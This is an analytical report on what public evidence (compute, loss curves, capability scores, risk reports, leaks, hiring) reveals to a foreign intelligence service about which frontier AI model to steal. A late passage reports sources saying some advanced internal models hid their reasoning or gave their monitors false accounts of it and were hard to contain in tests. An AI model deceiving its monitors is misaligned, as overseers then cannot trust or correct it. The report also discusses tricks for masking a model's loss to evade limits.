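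The same chips can train a model, run experiments or serve customers, and the data center looks the same in each case. Financial accounts help somewhat to distinguish these uses. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. Before the filing, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of Anthropic's own projections to break down the company's spending.

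But research and development includes small experiments, abandoned runs and exploratory models that Anthropic never intends to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some finer detail and proposes that the public should be able to track how compute is allocated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that research led by AI systems took about 12%. Both percentages describe a single week in July, and Anthropic published them two months later, by which time new training runs could have changed the allocation several times.

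Training a frontier model can also take only a small share of a large lab's computing. With a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, a lab could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, and more than a hundred times that in a year. Even a precise estimate of its total capacity would therefore not show whether the lab was training one enormous model or training dozens of moderate ones and serving many customers.

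Outsiders often estimate a model's size from the largest training run that the hardware would allow. A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, starts from the gigawatt of Google chips that Anthropic expected by late 2026 and concludes that a model with about 3 trillion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) might make the best use of a training system that size. This is a sensible way to estimate what a lab could train, but the lab may have chosen to train a much smaller model.

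### How far off the estimates were

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also contains the company's pretraining loss curve, gave outsiders a rare chance to check public estimates of training compute, which had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points that day, and the Chinese press had them by the next afternoon. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that some were well below that threshold. He also conceded that publishing the information would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat.

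The same mistake had occurred before. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, treated Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic told him that it wasn't one and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That cost is consistent with a smaller model, because at the assumed price of $2 an hour and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and $30 million would buy only about a fifth of that compute.

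Anthropic's figures come from the company alone, and it had a policy reason to publish them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had been calling since June for regulators to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, and low training-compute figures support that request. But the change would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, and McCandlish expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their data. If so, the outside estimates may be more accurate for other labs.

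Readers quickly noticed how much the wording left open. The first post in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) records McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the missing compute isn't simply in the later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. A thief would be most interested in those exceptions, but the statement doesn't identify them, and it covers only released models.

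The disclosure also makes hidden facilities more of a concern. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and less than five months to train a model that required half as many. A facility with that many chips is about the smallest that satellites reliably detect. A developer with methods as good as Anthropic's could thus train a strong model at a site that outsiders might overlook, if it were patient. BackslashN thinks this is bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters. Satellite images would also be less useful to a service looking for a secret project, although the American labs are running their models in publicly known data centers.

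### Why equal compute doesn't give equal models

Knowing a model's exact training compute would not be enough to tell how good the model is, because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this improvement by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had been scored on all the same tests, so they fitted a statistical model that gives each AI model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. This put all the models on one scale, so the researchers could estimate how much less compute later developers needed to reach the same capability.

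They estimate that efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year, so the same result takes about a sixth as much compute a year later. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). Overestimating a model's compute by a factor of ten is therefore an error equal to about 15 months of algorithmic progress. At the slower rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, the same error equals more than two years of progress.

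Such errors are large compared with the actual gaps between competitors. On the sixfold estimate, half a year of progress in methods is equivalent to about 2.4 times as much compute. If two developers had equal hardware but one had methods six months ahead, an analyst could not tell which was ahead from their compute alone, however accurately it was measured. A single yearly rate is also a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's invented example is a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. The same stolen or published idea could therefore be worth more to a lab that trains at larger scale.

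A spy who targets the biggest model can miss better ones. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in early 2025 as its largest model yet, scores 2.09 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, while the small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 on its high setting and o3 scores 2.51.

Reinforcement learning explains much of that result. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model, according to Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy staff. Developers then found that a little reinforcement learning on reasoning problems could improve a model far more than the same compute would in pretraining. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. The extra training likely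 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, and o1 also gained from spending more time on each answer.

Developers can also use compute to improve a model without counting it in that model's total. In distillation, a lab uses a large "teacher" model to help train a smaller one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Someone who counted only the compute used to train the small model would badly underestimate that model. The same can happen when a lab uses a strong model to write training data, or trains separate models to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

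Compute has probably become an even weaker guide to capability since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast as in the two years before. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithmic progress, and the rest to larger training runs and spending on data. That is one observer's rough guess, but it agrees with what Kaplan and McCandlish report from inside a lab.

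A model's capability also depends on how much compute its user gives it. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that letting AI agents compute for longer changed both their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A thief with few chips may therefore be unable to reproduce the results that a lab with plenty of chips gets from the same weights.

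### What a service could still use

Compute still helps to list the developers worth watching. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization, which is more than most companies could afford. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend most, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But the list will get longer as methods improve and hardware spreads. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a site that was exceptional two years ago no longer stands out.

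Contracts and construction also help with timing. A service that knew when a lab's next large block of chips would start running could work out the earliest date a much larger training run could begin there. It still couldn't tell whether the lab had bought the chips for a new model or for customers. A jump in spending wouldn't be much of a clue either, since You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a company can double its spending within eight months without doing anything unusual.

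Compute is least helpful for choosing among models inside one lab. A helpful-only version, a model organism and the version intended for release may have almost the same training compute if they come from one pretraining run. The same is true of a successful and a failed attempt at reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model. To tell which model is worth stealing, a service needs evidence of what the models can do.

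## What developers and their executives disclose, and whether saying less would help

Labs publish some of what they know about their models to win customers, satisfy regulators or support a policy position. For years most of this material described models that anyone could already use. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to publish measurements of models they had not released. These measurements give a foreign service some of the evidence it can't get by looking at compute.

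### What labs publish before a release

A system card usually appears on release day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, when the first organizations got access to the model. OpenAI amended it six days later to explain the limits of its safety tests more fully. A foreign service can learn a lot from a system card, but by the time the card is published, the service can learn more by using the model.

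Models released only to selected partners are an exception. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview although the public couldn't use it. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used those results to introduce its own version of the index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method to combine many internal and public tests into one capability score.

Risk reports can reveal more because they don't have to wait for a model's release. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the models it had in mid-July. The company removes passages it considers sensitive from the public version but has shown the full text to an outside reviewer, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. METR's reviews take time. Its review of the August report's treatment of misalignment came out on 20 October, and *Review of the "Risks from automated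 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November.

| Publication | When it appears | What it can reveal about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Usually on release day | Little, except for models limited to selected partners |
| Anthropic's risk reports | February and August 2026, independently of releases | That such models exist and roughly how strong they are |
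| METR's reviews of those reports | Two to three months after the report | Whether the lab's evidence supports its conclusions |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | November 2026, before the release of some models it covers | Capability scores of internal models |
| Loss curves | November and December 2026, before the release of the newest models | Pretraining loss and, from Anthropic, capability scores |

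### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to a model from that month that the company had not released. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. Repeating this for every token in a text gives:

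loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the token that actually came next)

A model that predicted every token correctly and with complete certainty would have a loss of zero. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The newest figures are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, and 0.732 for the unreleased model. They appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on both companies' curves by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Reversing the formula converts these four losses, in order, to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, 47% and 48% for the right token.

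Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step. Models below 0.8 brought big advances in computer security and mathematics. Pachocki writes that soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

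A reader can also use the curve to estimate timing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the difference of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model equals about ten weeks of progress. If the rate held, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's window two and a half to four months after the November model. A foreign service could use that to guess when the next important model will exist, although it would have to trust both the trend and Pachocki's expectation.

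The trend may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this worry about the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits to testing on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and a better model could show the same loss.

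In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. He wants labs to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures, starting with Claude 1 in March 2023. They include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 had published the figures online by 6:35 the next morning, Beijing time. The table lists the 2026 models that have both a reported loss and a reported score on Anthropic's capability index.

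| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, the best released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From this, an analyst can learn several things that compute could not show. Anthropic has stronger models than the ones it sells, and Kaplan confirms in the chart's caption that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one deployed inside the company. That model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, while Fable 5.1 had improved on Fable 5 by only 4.7. The September model was also ahead of anything Anthropic had released by December. Between August and November the internal models gained 10.5 points, or 3.5 a month, so a 6.9-point lead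 is about two months of work at that pace.

A reader could also guess, with less confidence, that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by putting a pretrained model similar to the August model's through more reinforcement learning before release. The August model has almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but a lower score, which fits that guess, though two separate models could also produce those numbers.

The table leaves out much of what a thief would want to know. A score averaged over many tests doesn't show whether the November model is unusually good at a particular task such as finding software flaws, how many chips it needs to run, or how many variants of it exist.

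Comparisons with OpenAI are less reliable. Anthropic gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 176.4, but 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration the public gets. Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model, and OpenAI published only that model's loss.

### What loss leaves out

The losses OpenAI and Anthropic report don't show which company's model is better, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. OpenAI's November model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. If one lab averaged the loss over tokens and another over characters, and a token had four characters on average, a model with a loss of 0.8 at the first lab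 would have a loss of 0.2 at the second. The choice of text also matters, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel.

OpenAI tests its models on its own source code, which isn't on the internet, so they can't have memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes quoting OpenAI staff, records their joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's single store of code. Because the code is private, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement.

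Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one test dataset for all the frontier companies. A common test would make joint limits easier to enforce, but if the companies published the results, a thief could also see which lab was ahead in pretraining.

A larger problem is that the measurement happens before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has a loss of 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and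 was far more useful.

A foreign service therefore can't use loss to distinguish two internal models built on the same pretrained model, even if one is much stronger. Loss can still give an early indication of strength, because a lab can measure it before there is a finished model to steal, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the forecast has become harder to make. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss has been falling several times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

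A lab could also publish a misleading figure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it would give those tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. They are worried about companies evading a limit, but a company could use the same trick to make a strong model look ordinary to a spy. There is no sign that either company has done so. Capability scores are harder to lower this way, since the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

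### Executives' statements as evidence

Executives hear about a new model long before outsiders do, but they seldom speak only to inform. OpenAI sells subscriptions, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and both companies want to influence regulation. The same executive may want a model to look strong to customers and manageable to regulators. Outsiders can check a few of the companies' claims against later evidence.

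On 3 September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and called it the most intelligent model in the world. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that selected organizations would get the model that day and paying users over the following days. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra 61 points, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, and also fewer than a new model from Meta (quoted in Willison, 2026).

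OpenAI had also reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments. It used its own harness, the software that manages a model's work between requests. Willison reports that the model scored 62.7% with the test's default harness. Much of the difference comes from software outside the model file, so a thief who stole only the weights would have to build a similar harness to get the higher score.

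So OpenAI overstated its model's general ability, but a service that dismissed the announcement would also have been wrong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, while Sol scored 78.5%. Astra also easily beat Sol at working out what a program does without its source code. A service interested in cyber operations would have found a large improvement that didn't appear at all in Artificial Analysis's general index.

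Anthropic erred in the other direction. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR also thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

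The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it made the figure look more certain and more comfortable than it was. A foreign analyst who relied on it would have underestimated the models Anthropic was using internally.

An earlier claim held up better. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. But METR agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and experience since the release indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

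Anthropic's claims about how much Mythos raised its staff's productivity are harder to check, because outsiders can't observe the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined them on its blog, where readers agreed that Anthropic had a lot to clarify. One commenter argued that the share of work done by AI is not very informative, since a company with AI takes on different work. Staff who can get a program written in minutes will ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Measures of how much faster people work are better but still count some of this extra output as progress.

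Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies a similar argument to Anthropic's figures for code output. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each advance needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the other half would take as long as before, so the lab could at most double its pace. If code output has more than doubled, research can't have sped up by as much. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Either way, a foreign service would have difficulty judging a model's strength from a productivity figure, because the figure can reflect a change in how staff work as much as the strength of the model.

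Executives' warnings deserve more weight than skeptics gave them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration when they examined Anthropic, but did. People outside the labs may discount executives' warnings because the warnings also advertise the product. An intelligence service that took Amodei literally would have been closer to METR's conclusion two months before METR published it.

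In these cases the errors suited the audience, with OpenAI exaggerating to customers and Anthropic giving readers of a risk report the reassuring version. A few examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest considering a statement's audience before deciding how to correct it. A demonstrated result needs less correction. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model, outsiders could check the proof without trusting the company. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that many took the proof as a sign that the model could also improve AI itself, which is a reasonable guess but not one the proof establishes.

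### Would publishing less protect the models?

Anthropic had made a different choice two and a half weeks before Pachocki decided that openness was worth its drawbacks. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

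METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes only part of what METR found. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

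Kahn describes two of the restrictions. METR could not assess how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. It also could not publish the company's own estimate of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs and how much from better training methods. AI safety experts criticized Anthropic heavily for both restrictions.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions makes sense for research methods. A rival that learned which kinds of research had worked could pursue them too, and a foreign service could direct its spies to them. That is a real danger if, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue, some insights are worth more than any single model. But a service choosing which model to steal mainly needs to know which one is best and by how much, and METR's public report still included scores for some internal models. The redactions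 therefore seem better at protecting know-how than at keeping a thief from recognizing a valuable model.

Anthropic's view of what was too sensitive may also have changed quickly. After OpenAI published its curve, Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained the equivalent figures for Anthropic, though he stressed that he had no inside information. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. If Calvin was right, Anthropic had withheld the figures as too useful to competitors and then released them within a month. By then OpenAI had published its own figures and people were urging Anthropic to follow, but Anthropic's figures could hardly have gone out of date.

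Disclosing less would also leave the public, Congress and other labs less informed. The public learned how close Anthropic's private estimate had been to two only because METR had read the private report. In November, anyone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz thinks the scores for internal models rule that out. He also wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Joint limits are also difficult if each lab hides its position, because none can tell whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Mowshowitz called on Google and the other labs to publish their losses as well.

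Withholding the curves would not have hidden the models' existence. Mills reported that both companies held much stronger models than they sold, and the Riemann proof suggested that Anthropic had one. Without the curves, a foreign service would have been less sure how far ahead the model was, when it had appeared and whether a newer one had replaced it. Those details would help it decide whether to act now or wait. But they wouldn't help it pick out the right file among several variants, and a service with a well-placed employee could learn them anyway.

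Secrecy therefore most hinders services with poor access, which are also the least able to steal a model. The public and most legislators have no intelligence sources, so they lose the information altogether. This is a stronger argument for publishing how capable internal models are than for publishing how the lab made them. The argument weakens if a capable service has few people inside the lab and needs public evidence to justify a risky operation, because a precise figure from the lab could then be enough to get the operation approved.

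### Delay, auditors and governments

Labs could publish the same measurements a few months later. A thief gains most from recognizing a model before its release, so the delay would remove much of the benefit. OpenAI could have left the unreleased model off its curve with little loss to public understanding, because Cotra and colleagues didn't use it when they estimated the sevenfold acceleration.

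A delay would have had a bigger downside for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The change isn't huge, but it concerns the question METR had gone there to answer. Delays also work poorly with joint limits, because a limit on the next model is no use if the other labs learn about that model only after it has crossed the limit.

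Disclosing current figures only to auditors avoids this problem. Anthropic first shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR as a trial, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Then, in March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its users' work, and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). These comments let readers judge whether a company is hiding trade secrets or bad news.

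Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment, and that the evaluators would test internal models directly. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the pretraining code and data too, to check that a company isn't manipulating its loss. Auditors could also train a model briefly to bring out abilities the company had deliberately obscured. An auditor who did all this would know a great deal about which model mattered and how the lab had built it.

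That makes the auditors a target for espionage. Every evaluator with employee-like access could leak information, willingly or not. A few dozen evaluators would add little to the risk at a company with thousands of staff, but each could pose a greater risk than a typical employee because evaluators bring together information that most employees see only in part. Smaller teams would reduce that exposure but take longer to finish their reviews, which already appear two or three months after the reports they cover.

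Auditing also depends on what the company allows. METR could examine pretraining data at Anthropic but not the split between capability and safety research, and when METR can't publish its evidence, the public has to trust its conclusions. Governments could use their legal powers to demand more than METR can, but they would have to keep the information safe from foreign services.

A joint limit creates a further problem that secrecy doesn't solve. Larsen and colleagues warn that if labs stop training stronger models but keep improving their methods, they will build up unused algorithmic advances that others could steal. A rival that ignored the limit could use them immediately, while the lab that developed them held back. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on methods too, which would require auditors to see even more of the lab's work.

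An auditor could keep the exact figures private and announce only whether each lab was below the limit. Rival labs would still have the information they needed to keep to the agreement, and a foreign service would learn much less than it can from a curve. The service would still learn when a lab had reached the limit and therefore had a model worth looking for.

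## What leaks, hiring and partner access reveal

Labs choose what goes into a system card or a loss curve, and when to publish it. They have less control over accidental leaks, what employees tell reporters, and what outsiders learn from early access to a model. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, is an unusually well-documented example because reporters wrote about it before Anthropic announced it.

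### How Mythos became known

On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft product announcement in a data store that anyone could search (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Claude Mythos, by far the most powerful model it had developed. The model belonged to a new tier, Capybara, above Opus, previously the company's top line. It scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and Anthropic considered it far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities. It was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic planned to give it first to organizations that defend software.

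Anthropic confirmed much of this when Fortune asked. A spokesperson said the company was testing a general-purpose model with early access customers, and that it was the most capable Anthropic had built, with meaningful advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. The spokesperson didn't repeat the claim that the model was far ahead of every other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic also played down the leak, saying the files were early drafts and did not involve its AI systems or core infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*).

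A foreign analyst could have learned from the draft that a particular lab had a finished model, how it ranked against a model anybody could try, and what it was especially good at, none of which a satellite image would show. The remark about running costs would interest a state with few chips. But the draft was marketing copy, and Nolan quotes no scores from it. Anthropic couldn't know what its rivals were keeping secret, so its claim to lead every other model covered at most the ones it knew about. The number of models was also unclear at first, because the draft used both Mythos and Capybara for what appeared to be a single model.

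No service could have counted on such a mistake. The store held nearly 3,000 unpublished items, many of them discarded images, banners and logos. Still, such accidents aren't rare, and Nolan mentions earlier ones at Apple and Google.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other, unnamed organizations. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks, so people outside Anthropic probably had first-hand knowledge of it when the draft leaked.

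The announcement also included a price of $125 per million tokens of output, or 12.5 cents per thousand, which is about 25 times the running cost that RAND gave in 2024. A price includes profit and reflects what customers will pay, so the difference in running cost is probably smaller. But the price fits the draft's remark that the model was expensive to run.

On the day of the announcement, a small private online group gained access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor's environment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, when the group was still using the model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group exists to gather intelligence on unreleased AI models, and it proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration.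 Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment. It doesn't appear to have published its findings.

The Discord group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos could put questions to the model but did not have its weights. By its own account, the group also learned little about the ability that made Mythos important. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that members used the model to build simple websites. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but there is no other evidence for this.

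David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that if a random online forum had access, China did too. He offered no evidence for this guess. He argued more convincingly that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies likely had access. In June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so (*Anthropic's Expanding Project Glasswing (2026)*), so the number of people who could describe the model from experience must have grown considerably.

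Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that CISA, the American agency that protects critical infrastructure, did not yet have access to Mythos in April, although the National Security Agency was already using it. For a time, a group of hobbyists therefore had more direct experience of the model than CISA, one of the agencies responsible for defending against models like it.

### What came out through staff

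In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

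According to the article, the hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology. The article doesn't mention any measurement of what an unreleased model could do, though employees in such a forum might well discuss one. The public heard about the intrusion more than a year after it happened, so a lack of news about leaks is weak evidence that a lab has kept its secrets.

The people who spoke to Mills for Axios in November 2026 worried mainly about the models themselves. They said rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the newest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Mills adds that the models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

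Mills had enough sources that a reader could be fairly confident stronger models existed. How much stronger is harder to tell, because Mills names no model and gives no score or completion date. An analyst who had only the phrase "far more powerful" might have guessed a lead of a year. The capability scores that Anthropic published ten days later imply a lead of about two months for its own best model. The sources may have been thinking of particular abilities that an average score hides, or two months may now feel like a long time inside a lab.

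The sources also had a reason to emphasize the models' power. Many feared that executives would put profit before safety, and a frightening account might make that less likely. That motive is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on their description, even though they may not have exaggerated.

Leaked claims about how well a developer can control a model could matter as much to a thief as claims about how powerful it is. If a developer with full knowledge of a model's training can't reliably control it, a foreign service that has only the weights will probably do no better. A service that believed such a claim might prefer an older, more obedient model.

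The leaked Mythos draft was more useful for choosing a target than either the forum posts or the interviews. It named one model, described how complete it was and compared it with a public model. The posts and interviews came from people closer to the work, but what the public knows of them doesn't identify a model.

### Hiring and departures

To hire good engineers, a company has to tell them something about the work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked at the roles leading American labs were advertising in early March 2026.

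| Lab | Open roles | What the roles suggest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 for its own chips, 15 for a consumer device, 7 in robotics | It is designing chips and a portable device with a camera |
| Google DeepMind | 9 in robotics, 2 for extended-reality glasses | It is building a humanoid robot with dexterous hands |
| xAI | 27 for preparing human data | It prefers to label training data in-house |
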